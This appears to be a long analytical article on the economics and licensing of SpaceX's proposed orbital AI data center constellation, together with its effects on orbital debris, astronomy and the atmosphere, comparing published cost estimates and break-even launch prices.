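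Van Berkel's figures for a ground data center are similar in total, at $35 to $60 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for energy. But he assigns only 35 to 40 percent of the construction cost to computing hardware, while Epoch AI assigns it about two-thirds. The chips cost about the same wherever they run, so satellites can replace only the buildings, power and cooling. His split puts those at well over $20 billion, which makes orbit look more competitive than it is. Two other estimates support Epoch AI. Forethought puts the computing hardware at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, and Nishball and colleagues' figures for a small cluster scale up to a total of $46 billion.

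### What an earlier start is worth

Musk's stronger argument is that companies could add computing faster in orbit, and to a larger total, than on the ground. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can support $12 to $13 billion of revenue a year, and that getting 200 megawatts running six months early is worth $400 to $500 million. At that rate, getting a full gigawatt running a year early would be worth $4 to $5 billion. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure for annual cost from the revenue gives about the same answer.

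Both calculations assume that a company without a site waits to buy chips until it has one. If it has already paid for the chips, a year's delay costs it nearly all of the $12 billion in revenue. Musk predicted this situation when he said that companies would soon have chips they could not turn on.

Computing prices in 2026 suggest an even higher value. SpaceX rents out Colossus 1, a data center of about 300 megawatts, for $15 billion a year, according to Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space*. That is $50 billion per gigawatt per year, about four times Nishball and colleagues' figure. But a satellite launched in 2029 would have to earn revenue until 2034 to justify its cost, and rents this high are unlikely to last that long.

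However, a head start is worth nothing while chips are scarcer than places to run them. Nishball and colleagues expect this shortage of chips to last for the next few years, with tens of gigawatts of spare data center capacity.

### The price of launch and of the satellites

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites weighs 14,300 tons at SpaceX's stated ratio. The launch bill depends on the price per kilogram and on whether that ratio holds:

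| Launch price per kilogram | At AI1's 14.3 kg per kilowatt | At 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2.9 billion | $8 billion |
| $1,000 | $14 billion | $40 billion |
| $1,500 | $21 billion | $60 billion |
| $3,360 | $48 billion | $134 billion |

The last row is Turyshev's benchmark, the Falcon 9 list price of $74 million for up to 22 tons. Forethought puts the current launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, and Nishball and colleagues put it at $1,400 to $1,800. These lower figures are probably closer to what SpaceX spends on a flight, which is the fairer measure for a company launching its own satellites.

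Starship should be much cheaper if SpaceX can reuse it. Forethought assumes that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly. If both stages last ten flights, each flight costs $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with a payload of 150 tons. With 25 flights per rocket, the cost is about $51 per kilogram. Propellant and ground operations would keep it from falling much below $13, even with unlimited reuse. If SpaceX recovered only the booster, the cost would be about $228 per kilogram.

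These figures assume more payload than the current Starship can carry. It could take about 67 tons to AI1's orbit, so the same $14 million flight would cost about $210 per kilogram. Even a price of $200 per kilogram therefore depends on reuse that SpaceX has not yet achieved.

Building the satellites may cost more than launching them. Outside analysts have estimated that SpaceX spends roughly $800,000 on each Starlink V2 Mini, which weighs about 800 kilograms, so $1,000 per kilogram is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would cost $14 billion without chips. AI1 should be cheaper per kilogram, since it lacks Starlink's large antennas and SpaceX would make far more of them.

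Nishball and colleagues are less optimistic. They price a satellite for 16 Nvidia GPUs, drawing 30.5 kilowatts, at $3.1 million without the chips, including $1.6 million for launch. Their launch prices imply that the satellite would weigh about a ton, or 33 kilograms per kilowatt, and cost about $1,500 per kilogram to build. If launch fell to $250 per kilogram and nothing else changed, the satellites and their launch would still cost $57 billion per gigawatt, four times Epoch AI's figure for a building on the ground.

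### Turyshev's break-even rule

Turyshev combines these costs in one inequality. Orbit can compete on cost only if

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

- L is the price of launching one kilogram to the satellite's working orbit.
- B is the cost of building and testing one kilogram of satellite.
- m is the mass per kilowatt.
- C_link is the cost, per kilowatt, of exchanging data with the ground.
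- C_ops covers insurance, disposal, regulatory compliance and other costs that do not depend on mass.
- C_ground is the cost per kilowatt of the buildings, power and cooling that the satellite replaces. Turyshev uses $10,000 to $40,000, without chips.

He adds a second condition, that the links can carry all the data the work needs from the ground, and text inference easily meets it.

Ignoring the link and operating costs for a moment, the most that launch and construction can cost together is C_ground divided by m:

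| Ground facility, per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt | 17.9 kg (AI1, if its ratio uses peak power) | 14.3 kg (AI1 as stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $250 per kg | $560 per kg | $700 per kg |
| $20,000 | $500 per kg | $1,120 per kg | $1,400 per kg |
| $40,000 | $1,000 per kg | $2,230 per kg | $2,800 per kg |

At Falcon 9's list price, launch alone would cost more than an equivalent facility on the ground in every case. At Starship prices, the result depends on the satellite's mass per kilowatt. Suppose a ground facility costs $10,000 per kilowatt and launch costs $200 per kilogram. If the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, matching the ground cost leaves only $50 per kilogram to build it, which is far too little. At AI1's stated mass, it leaves $500 per kilogram.

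This is why SpaceX's claim of 70 kilowatts per ton matters so much, and why the lack of a public weight breakdown is a significant gap in the case. A lighter satellite may not cost less to build, however, because thin carbon radiators and very light solar arrays cost more per kilogram than ordinary ones. If SpaceX got from 40 kilograms per kilowatt to 14.3 by using materials that cost 2.8 times as much per kilogram, it would save money on launch but not on construction.

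The omitted terms lower the limits. Every $1,000 per kilowatt of link and operating costs takes $25 per kilogram off the allowance at 40 kilograms and $70 at 14.3. Turyshev then multiplies the cost of orbit by a penalty for satellites that fail early:

penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the share of satellites lost per year and T is the planned life in years. Losing 10 percent a year over five years raises the cost of delivered computing by 27 percent, and losing 20 percent a year raises it by 58 percent. If computing hardware also becomes 20 percent less competitive each year, the increase at the lower loss rate goes from 27 to 93 percent. The 93 percent figure overstates orbit's disadvantage compared with the ground, where chips become outdated just as quickly.

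Turyshev's basic limits are too generous in another way. They compare purchase prices, although a building lasts 15 or 20 years and an AI1 satellite about five. Epoch AI's method corrects for this by charging 13 percent of a building's cost to each year and 24 percent of the chips' cost. The $14 billion of buildings and equipment then costs $1.8 billion a year, and van Berkel's running costs bring the total to $2.7 billion. Satellites wear out about as fast as chips, so the same $2.7 billion a year would pay for

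$2.7 billion ÷ 0.24 = about $11.3 billion of satellites and launches

That is roughly $790 per kilogram at AI1's stated mass and $280 at 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

### A full sum for AI1

The next estimate uses SpaceX's mass figure and assumes that launch costs $200 per kilogram and that construction costs $500 per kilogram, half the Starlink figure. It excludes the chips, which cost about $30 billion whether they are in orbit or on the ground.

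| One gigawatt of AI1 satellites | Cost |
|---|---|
| Launching 14,300 tons | $2.9 billion |
| Building the satellites | $7.2 billion |
| 16 percent more satellites, to make up for failed chips | $1.6 billion |
| Chips idle for two extra months before they start work | $1.0 billion |
| Losing one flight in 50, including its chips | $0.8 billion |
| Five years of data traffic with the ground | $0.5 billion |
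| Total | $14.0 billion |

The 16 percent figure is based on an assumption that 6 percent of the chips fail each year. A ground operator also has to buy replacement chips, so the table includes only the extra satellites and launches.

Idle time is expensive because $30 billion of chips with a five-year life lose about $500 million of value a month. Before SpaceX can use the chips, it has to install them in a satellite, test it, wait for a launch and move the satellite to its final orbit. Even a quick deployment would take about two months longer than one on the ground.

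A Starship carrying 46 satellites would have about $166 million of chips on board. An insurer would charge more than the average loss in the table, so SpaceX would probably bear the risk itself.

The data charge assumes that the satellites handle text and that prompts are ten times as long as answers, which works out to 1.3 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. At one cent per gigabyte, data transfer for a gigawatt of satellites would cost about $90 million a year. Turyshev's example of a more data-heavy workload uses 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, which would cost about $1 billion a year at the same price.

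On these assumptions, computing in orbit costs $14.0 billion, which is above the break-even of $11.3 billion. With the chips included, it is about 7 percent more expensive than computing on the ground. A one-year head start would be worth more than the difference. Musk's forecast is therefore not absurd, but the small difference depends on a satellite mass, a construction cost and a launch price that SpaceX has not yet achieved.

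### Why published break-even prices differ

Estimates of the launch price at which orbit becomes competitive range from $50 to $250 per kilogram. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things:

| Launch price per kilogram | What costs the same in orbit and on the ground | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Round-the-clock solar power, with batteries or gas on the ground | Forethought |
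| $200 | Launching the satellite, against the electricity it saves | Google |
| $100 | A whole data center over five years | Forethought |
| $50 | Solar power in orbit, against the cheapest power source on the ground | Forethought |

Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram comes from its Suncatcher paper. The figures for AI1 closely match it, since the $2.9 billion launch bill nearly equals the $3 billion of electricity saved. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so a launch price of $200 per kilogram cannot alone make orbit cheaper.

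Google expects launch prices to fall as SpaceX gains experience. Reaching $200 per kilogram would take about 1,800 Starship flights of 200 tons each, according to Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*. Those flights could carry about 25 gigawatts of AI1 satellites. With 70 percent less mass launched, the price would fall only to about $300. Google also added up the cost of Starship's parts and got less than $60 per kilogram, before any profit for SpaceX, if the main components fly ten times. The estimate based on experience suggests that SpaceX may have to launch many gigawatts of satellites before launching them makes economic sense. Forethought thinks SpaceX could have a reason to accept early losses, since it would probably be the only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years and could secure the market before rivals caught up.

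Forethought's comparison of whole data centers is the most favorable to Musk. It estimates the five-year cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $37.6 billion on grid power, $36.8 billion on a private supply of solar power and gas, and $42.5 billion on solar panels and batteries alone. In orbit, the cost is $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers reduce the mass by 17 and 54 percent, respectively. The orbital estimates include an extra 38 percent on launch and non-chip hardware to cover failures.

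Nishball and colleagues find that with 2026 technology, owning a GPU costs $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for radiation and failed chips that nobody can replace raises those costs to $10.91 and $2.49. In their main scenario, orbit is about 30 percent more expensive than the ground by the early 2030s and reaches parity around 2040. They also model an "Elon Musk" scenario, which assumes that the growth of data centers on the ground slows sharply after 2028 and that building them gets more expensive. Orbit nearly reaches parity by the early 2030s under those assumptions, but the scenario is not independent evidence that Musk is right about them.

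BCG estimates that orbital data centers would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth. It thinks they could be technically feasible at scale within five to ten years but are unlikely to compete on cost. Stratechery also considers it cheaper to build on Earth, "all things being equal", but argues for orbit because local opposition and enormous demand could eventually leave companies with nowhere else to build. It expects the main customers to be AI agents that work without a person waiting for the answer, so they could use slower, cheaper chips and memory. Cheaper chips would reduce the largest cost both on Earth and in orbit, but they would also make the satellite a larger share of the total cost in orbit.

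SpaceX has said much more about power, mass and launch rates than about cost. Nishball and colleagues attribute to it a future Starship cost of about $250 per kilogram, which would raise the total for AI1 from $14.0 billion to about $14.8 billion. They also quote a promise in its registration statement of better "token economics", meaning cheaper AI output. SpaceX has offered Musk up to 302 million shares, worth $30 to $60 billion at the prices they assumed, for reaching 100 terawatts a year of computing away from Earth. As they describe it, the award does not require that computing to be cheaper than computing on the ground.

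### Altman's and Bezos's objections

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions. TechRadar quotes him citing the cost of launch compared with the cost of power on Earth, and the difficulty of repairing a broken GPU in space. He added that orbital data centers would "make sense someday". FOX Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* describes him as ruling them out for the next few years.

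Altman's first point is correct at present prices. Launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites at $1,500 per kilogram would cost seven times as much as the electricity they would save in five years. At Falcon 9's list price, it would cost 16 times as much. At $200 per kilogram, the launch cost would equal the savings, so this objection will weaken if Starship succeeds. Altman competes with Musk, and had reportedly considered buying the rocket company Stoke Space to put data centers in orbit, according to Ma.

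In the February interview, Musk had argued that the supply of power mattered more than its price. He had also proposed running the chips on the ground first to weed out early failures, and called the remaining chips "quite reliable". Nishball and colleagues estimate that 3 to 6 percent of GPUs on Earth need human attention each year. At those rates, failures add one or two billion dollars per gigawatt, which is significant but smaller than the uncertainty in launch or construction costs.

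Jeff Bezos of Blue Origin disagrees with Musk mainly about timing. At a conference in Turin in October 2025, he predicted that data centers in space would be cheaper than those on the ground within a couple of decades. Like Musk, he saw constant sunlight and the absence of weather as advantages, but he thought maintenance, upgrades and launch costs would be obstacles. His timetable is close to Nishball and colleagues' main scenario and at least several years later than Musk's. Blue Origin's rockets are well behind Starship, so a slower transition would suit him.

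### The inputs that decide the answer

Changing one assumption at a time in the $14.0 billion estimate for AI1 shows which of these disagreements matter most. The target is a cost below $11.3 billion.

| Assumption changed | Cost of one gigawatt in orbit, without chips |
|---|---|
| None | $14 billion |
| Launch at $50 per kilogram instead of $200 | $11 billion |
| Launch at $1,500 per kilogram | $36 billion |
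| Construction at $1,000 per kilogram instead of $500 | $22 billion |
| 17.9 kilograms per kilowatt instead of 14.3 | $17 billion |
| 40 kilograms per kilowatt | $35 billion |
| Satellites that last four years instead of five | $23 billion |

Mass and construction cost affect the total cost about as much as launch price, which gets most of the attention. Cutting the launch price from $200 to $50 per kilogram saves less than $3 billion, while doubling the construction cost adds more than $8 billion. Once Starship launches are reasonably cheap, SpaceX will have more to gain from improving its satellite factory than its rocket.

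The satellite's lifetime affects the cost because the chips are lost with it. A satellite that fails a year early wastes a fifth of the planned life of a rack worth about $3.6 million. On the ground, a failed pump or power supply seldom destroys the chips it serves.

Higher costs on the ground make orbit more competitive, but each extra dollar spent on a building that lasts 15 or 20 years justifies only about 54 cents of spending on satellites that last five. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of a site with its own power plant at $15 to $20 billion per gigawatt, and expect it to rise further if the industry has to build new factories for turbines and transformers. If the ground facility cost $20 billion and electricity 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even figure for orbit would rise from $11.3 billion to about $16.5 billion. AI1 would then cost less than computing on the ground under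 the optimistic assumptions, but not if the satellites weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt or cost as much per kilogram as Starlink's.

For Musk to be right by February 2029, SpaceX would have to meet its satellite weight target with nearly its first design, build satellites for about half of Starlink's estimated cost per kilogram, and reuse both stages of Starship many times. It would have a little over a year after the first launches, planned for late 2027, and none of these satellites would have lasted five years by then. Forethought estimates three to five years from May 2026 if Starship stays on schedule. That range extends to 2031 and is easier to defend, but even the 2031 date depends on a satellite about as light as SpaceX says AI1 will be.

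## Licensing, collisions, astronomy and the atmosphere

A company that puts its data centers in orbit deals with federal agencies instead of counties and utilities. SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, and the FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment five days later. The agency's Space Bureau approved it on November 25, less than ten months after SpaceX applied. Musk complained that a utility needs a year just to study a connection on the ground. SpaceX still needs separate FAA licenses for the launches.

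### What the FCC approved

The FCC licenses satellites because they use radio, but Starmind will use very little. Its satellites will send their data by laser, which needs no FCC license. SpaceX may use radio only as a backup for tracking and commanding the satellites, at 28.6–29.1 gigahertz up and 18.8–19.3 gigahertz down. It must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

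The FCC labeled its 14-page order, DA 26-1273, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). In a technical attachment to its application, SpaceX had asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers, in sun-synchronous orbits and in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. The FCC approved six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, each with its own inclination. A sun-synchronous orbit at those heights must be tilted 97.4 to 99.5 degrees.

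SpaceX can't use most of that range yet. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 kilometers, as GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains. The other four start at 686 kilometers or higher, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan and get its license modified before launching there. Canales (2026), in *Starmind: licensed, not proven*, notes that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 kilometers. Musk said in June that AI1 would fly at 600 to 800 kilometers, so SpaceX will have to fly the first satellites lower or wait for a second approval.

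The deadlines are far looser than Musk's timetable. The last column below assumes that launches grow smoothly between his June targets and then hold steady at the rate he set for the end of 2029:

| Satellites working in orbit | FCC deadline | Date implied by Musk's targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2033 | Late 2027 |
| 100,000 | November 2035 | Mid-2029 |
| 500,000 | November 2038 | Early 2030 |
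| 1 million | November 2040 | Second half of 2030 |

On Musk's schedule, SpaceX would launch every satellite the license allows three years before the FCC requires any to be working. The FCC's schedule is steepest from 2038 to 2040, when it requires 250,000 additional satellites a year. Those satellites would add 30 gigawatts of AI1 computing a year, less than a third of Musk's target for 2029.

SpaceX risks little by missing the deadlines. The FCC normally makes satellite companies post a bond that they forfeit if they don't launch, but its new rules exempt systems licensed outside a processing round. In a processing round, the agency weighs rival requests for the same frequencies together. SpaceX had asked to skip that step, arguing that its launch record made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative". Newsweek found nothing in the authorization about whether SpaceX must launch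 all one million satellites. Under the FCC's longstanding practice, an operator that misses a later deadline keeps its rights to satellites already in orbit, so one million is best read as a maximum.

The FCC did not decide whether the plan can work, and Canales reports that it declined to judge whether orbital data centers are commercially viable, so the license is not evidence about cost, cooling or launch rates. The license lasts only 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

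### Who objected

Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) formally asked the FCC to refuse the license. They cited collisions, debris and harm to astronomy. The wider proceeding also covered radio interference. The two companies compete with SpaceX, so their motives deserve scrutiny, but Amazon also has satellites to protect. Amazon's internet constellation flies at about 590 to 630 kilometers, between SpaceX's approved bands and the four higher ones.

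*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, a research group that promotes the sustainable use of space, called for a "robust technical review" covering launches, reentries and the combined effect of all the planned constellations. The foundation did not ask for a refusal. In its own filing, *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application*, it thanked the FCC for consulting the public and acknowledged the role of American commercial innovation.

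In March, SpaceX answered all its critics together in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which emphasized the surging demand for AI computing. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) objected a week later that SpaceX had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering".

The FCC denied all three petitions and ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, Smith reports. Earthjustice and other groups condemned the FCC for carrying out no environmental review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026). The AAS argued that the FCC has to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The FAA studies the environmental effects of launches from each spaceport, but no American agency has taken responsibility for the effects of a million satellites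 in orbit or during reentry.

Keith (2026) reported in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* that the AAS was still warning of the damage a week after the decision. The Space Bureau acted on behalf of the FCC's commissioners, so opponents must ask the full commission to review the order before they can go to court. They have 30 days, until late December, to request that review. The commission is unlikely to reverse the bureau, since its chairman, Brendan Carr, praised the approval as opening "a bold new frontier".

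### Crowding at dawn and dusk

Musk told the Financial Times in 2021 that low orbit had room for tens of billions of satellites. By volume alone, he has a point. If SpaceX divided a million satellites evenly among its four upper bands, each 50 kilometers thick with a volume of about 33 billion cubic kilometers, every satellite would have a cube of space 51 kilometers on a side.

Dawn-dusk satellites cannot spread out that evenly, however, because their orbits have to stay close to the line between day and night. If they all cross the equator within half an hour of 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, they occupy about a twelfth of the band, and each satellite's cube shrinks to 22 kilometers on a side. A satellite covers that distance in three seconds. Each band would hold 250,000 satellites, more than 20 times as many as SpaceX has in orbit now.

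The satellites' speed relative to one another matters as much as the distance between them. Satellites in the same orbit follow one another at the same speed. Orbits that cross the equator at slightly different local times intersect near the poles, where satellites with crossing times of 5:30 and 6:30 would meet at about 1.9 kilometers per second. Smith points out that a satellite can also fly the route in reverse, going north at dusk instead of at dawn. If two companies chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would meet almost head-on over the equator, at about 15 kilometers per second.

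SpaceX can assign lanes to its own satellites, but not to other operators'. Starcloud has applied for 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies planning orbital data centers, only five of them American. In July, SpaceX also asked the FCC for 100,000 more Starlink satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). Canada's three RADARSAT Constellation satellites, at about 600 kilometers, use a dawn-dusk orbit for the same steady sunlight.

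Satellites avoid collisions by changing course slightly when tracking data predict a close pass. Starlink satellites made about 144,000 such maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, when SpaceX had roughly 7,000 in orbit, or about 40 a year per satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, more than one every second. This may be possible because software already handles the maneuvers automatically. But each one makes other operators' predictions out of date, so avoiding collisions depends on companies and governments sharing their plans quickly. The FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year how often it had to act to avoid a close approach, so outsiders will be able to see how the number of maneuvers grows.

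### Dead satellites and chain reactions

A satellite that stops responding can't dodge anything, so how long it stays in orbit is critical. The thin air at these altitudes slows it until it falls. AI1's huge panels would help here because they catch a lot of air for the satellite's weight. These rough estimates assume average solar activity and a 2.1-ton AI1 that tumbles. The last column is for a compact fragment, such as a piece of the computer, with far less surface for its weight:

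| Starting altitude | Dead AI1 falls after | Compact fragment falls after |
|---|---|---|
| 600 km | Under 1 year | 12 years |
| 700 km | 3 years | 50 years |
| 800 km | 11 years | 190 years |
| 900 km | 32 years | 550 years |
| 1,000 km | 70 years | 1,200 years |

The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to reenter within five years of the end of their missions. A dead AI1 satellite would meet that deadline without thrusters from altitudes up to about 730 kilometers. Above that, SpaceX needs the thrusters to still work, which is a good reason for the FCC to ask for more detail about the higher bands.

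If dead satellites drift at random through a band, the number of collisions among them is approximately

collisions per year = N² × σ × v ÷ (2 × V)

N is the number of dead satellites, σ is the area within which two of them would touch, v is their relative speed in kilometers per year, and V is the volume of the band. For two AI1s, σ is about 1,400 square meters. If 1,000 satellites were dead in one band near an altitude of 1,000 kilometers, or 0.4 percent of the satellites there, the formula gives one collision every 18 months at a relative speed of 1 kilometer per second, or about seven a year at 10 kilometers per second. Because N is squared, ten times as many dead satellites would cause a hundred times as many collisions.

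Each collision can create thousands of fragments that hit other satellites and create more, a chain reaction called the Kessler syndrome. The astrophysicist Adam Becker warned of this danger in the Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips (2026), *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, though he called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy" that would never happen. The two worst debris events so far happened within Starmind's altitude range, and much of the debris is still there. China destroyed one of its own satellites at about 865 kilometers in 2007, and an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 kilometers in 2009.

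Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, cites European Space Agency figures of more than a million objects between 1 and 10 centimeters across in low orbit. If these were spread evenly up to an altitude of 2,000 kilometers, one would hit each 4,000 square meters of satellite about once a year. Most hits on an AI1 would only put a hole in a panel. But if the computer and controls have a target area of 1.5 square meters, debris would hit them on nearly 400 satellites a year in a constellation of a million. At 10 kilometers per second, even a one-gram fragment carries about 17 times the energy of a rifle bullet. SpaceX would therefore lose hundreds of satellites a year to existing debris alone, and would have to rely on drag to remove the dead satellites.

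Altitude is the most important safety choice because it determines how long failed satellites and debris stay in orbit. Below 600 kilometers, atmospheric drag brings them down within years, but SpaceX wants to put most of the constellation higher, where that would take decades or centuries.

### The night sky

Marcy estimated how orbital data centers would look from the ground. He considered a structure that generates 5 gigawatts, the size Starcloud sketched in its 2024 white paper. At 25 percent efficiency it needs 15 square kilometers of solar panels, a square about 4 kilometers on a side. He compared that with Starlink V2 Mini satellites, which have about 105 square meters of panel and appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5. (Magnitudes run backward, so lower numbers are brighter, and the faintest stars visible without a telescope are about magnitude 6.)

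The structure has 140,000 times as much panel area, which makes it about 13 magnitudes brighter. It would shine at magnitude −5.5 to −7, about 100 times brighter than the brightest stars, and look almost as wide as the Moon. Marcy also warned that such structures would hide stars, for minutes at a time according to his abstract but for several seconds according to his main text. Both durations are too long, because a 4-kilometer object moving at 7.6 kilometers per second covers a star for about half a second.

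AI1 is much smaller than Marcy's structures, with 600 square meters of panel. By his method, it would be about six times as bright as a V2 Mini at the same distance. At 850 kilometers instead of 550, it would appear at roughly magnitude 5 to 6.5, near the limit of the naked eye. Astronomers have asked satellite companies to stay fainter than magnitude 7. A million AI1s would have the same total panel area as 40 of Marcy's structures and intercept the same amount of sunlight, but they would appear as a million faint points instead of 40 very bright ones.

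His calculation of when the satellites are visible applies directly to AI1. A dawn-dusk satellite never spends long in Earth's shadow, so an observer loses sight of it only when Earth's rotation carries the observer away from it. The angle of rotation needed is

α = arccos(R ÷ r)

where R is Earth's radius and r the radius of the orbit. At 500 kilometers α is 22 degrees, and Earth turns that far in 90 minutes. At 1,000 kilometers it is 30 degrees, or two hours. Near the equator the sky becomes fully dark about 72 minutes after sunset, so the highest satellites would remain visible for some 48 minutes of darkness, compared with 18 for the lowest. This supports the AAS's objection that higher orbits keep satellites bright for longer. At high latitudes in summer, observers would see them all night.

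Most dawn-dusk satellites would be below the horizon around midnight at middle latitudes, so they would mainly disrupt work that astronomers can only do in twilight, such as searching for asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction. The camera at the Rubin Observatory in Chile covers a patch of sky 3.5 degrees wide. It would record hundreds of streaks in a 30-second exposure if it were pointed into the densest part of a million-satellite band.

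The orbit also helps keep AI1 dim, which Marcy's scaling only partly accounts for. AI1's solar panels always face the Sun, so their bright front points away from an observer on the dark side of Earth. Most of the visible light would come from the satellite's body, edges and supports. SpaceX has made Starlink satellites dimmer by using dark paint, adding a mirror-like film that reflects sunlight away from Earth, and tilting the solar panels. The first two could also work on AI1, but tilting the panels would reduce its power. Marcy assumes that the data centers match Starlink's current dimming measures, without which they would be brighter. Only measurements of a prototype will show how bright AI1 is. A satellite that fails and tumbles could flash much more brightly.

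Paint cannot hide the heat that a satellite's radiators give off. A radiator at 55 °C emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, within the infrared range that passes through the atmosphere and that ground-based telescopes observe. The AAS raised this separately, according to GeekRadar. Radio astronomers have a similar concern because the LOFAR telescope in Europe has detected unintended radio noise from the electronics on Starlink satellites. AI1 would carry far more electronics, though SpaceX could shield them.

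### What burning satellites leave in the air

When a satellite reenters, air resistance heats it until much of it vaporizes. Aluminum vapor combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide, mostly 50 to 90 kilometers up. The particles drift down into the stratosphere over several years. There they absorb and scatter radiation, and their surfaces can speed up the reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA researchers sampling the stratosphere from an aircraft found metals from spacecraft in about 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles, as Murphy and colleagues reported in 2023.

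In 2025, Maloney and colleagues modeled the effect of 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year. In their simulations, parts of the upper atmosphere near the poles warmed by up to about 1.5 °C, and winds in the southern polar vortex slowed by about 10 percent.

If SpaceX replaces a million 2.1-ton satellites every five years and they all burn up, about 430,000 tons a year would reenter. That is the weight of whole satellites, though, and Maloney's figure is for oxide only. The conversion is

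oxide = weight reentering × share that is aluminum × share that vaporizes × 1.89

The last factor is the weight of the oxygen the aluminum picks up. Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a typical 250-kilogram satellite leaves 30 kilograms of oxide, or 12 percent of its weight. If 30 percent of the satellite is aluminum and all of it vaporizes, the figure rises to 57 percent.

| Constellation | Weight reentering per year | Oxide at 12% | Oxide at 57% |
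|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 satellites (1 gigawatt) | 3,500 tons | 420 tons | 2,000 tons |
| 195,000 satellites (23 gigawatts) | 83,000 tons | 10,000 tons | 47,000 tons |
| 1 million satellites (120 gigawatts) | 430,000 tons | 51,000 tons | 240,000 tons |

A one-gigawatt pilot would add little. The full constellation would produce 5 to 24 times as much as Maloney and colleagues modeled, or nearly double that if the satellites weigh four tons instead of 2.1. The effects may not grow in proportion. AI1 may contain less aluminum than an ordinary satellite, because much of its weight would be silicon, glass and possibly carbon, but those materials also burn up, and scientists know less about their effects on the stratosphere.

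SpaceX has asked for permission to avoid reentry for some of the higher satellites by moving them to another orbit around Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred that request, so for now SpaceX has to assume that these satellites will burn up. Lowering an AI1 from 1,000 kilometers with thrusters like Starlink's would take about 1.4 percent of its weight in propellant. Raising it to 1,500 kilometers would take about 1 percent, but it would stay there for centuries or longer. With 200,000 retirements a year, a million dead satellites would collect there in five years.

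Sending retired satellites into orbit around the Sun would avoid both pollution and debris near Earth. But each 2.1-ton satellite would need about 0.7 tons of propellant, raising SpaceX's launch weight by about a third, and its thrusters would still have to work. Reentry is therefore likely to remain the main disposal method. About 550 retired satellites a day would then descend through the orbits of Amazon's satellites, Starlink and the International Space Station.

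### Launch pollution and what orbit saves on the ground

Burning Starship's methane releases about 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide per flight. The comparison below covers one gigawatt of chips running continuously for five years and excludes emissions from making them. It assumes that manufacturing emits 600 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt of solar panels and 80 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of batteries. It spreads the emissions from making the ground panels over 25 years and those from making the batteries over 15.

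| One gigawatt for five years | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Gas power plant on the ground | 20 million tons |
| AI1 satellites: launches, liquid oxygen and solar panels | 1.3 million tons |
| Solar panels and batteries on the ground | 1 million tons |

If orbital computing replaces data centers that burn gas, it cuts carbon dioxide emissions by more than 90%, even if building the rest of the satellite adds several hundred thousand tons. It has no such advantage over solar-powered data centers on the ground. It also saves nothing if companies build both orbital and gas-powered data centers, as SpaceX is doing now.

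Rockets release some of their pollution in the stratosphere, where soot lasts for years and warms the air far more than it would near the ground. Today's rockets put about 1,000 tons of soot there each year. Soot from methane engines is poorly measured, but if they emit one gram per kilogram of fuel, the 4,300 flights a year needed to maintain a million satellites would produce about 4,700 tons annually, some of it below the stratosphere. The same flights would emit about 13 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 1 percent of what aviation emits. For a large constellation, soot and metal particles are a bigger concern than carbon dioxide.

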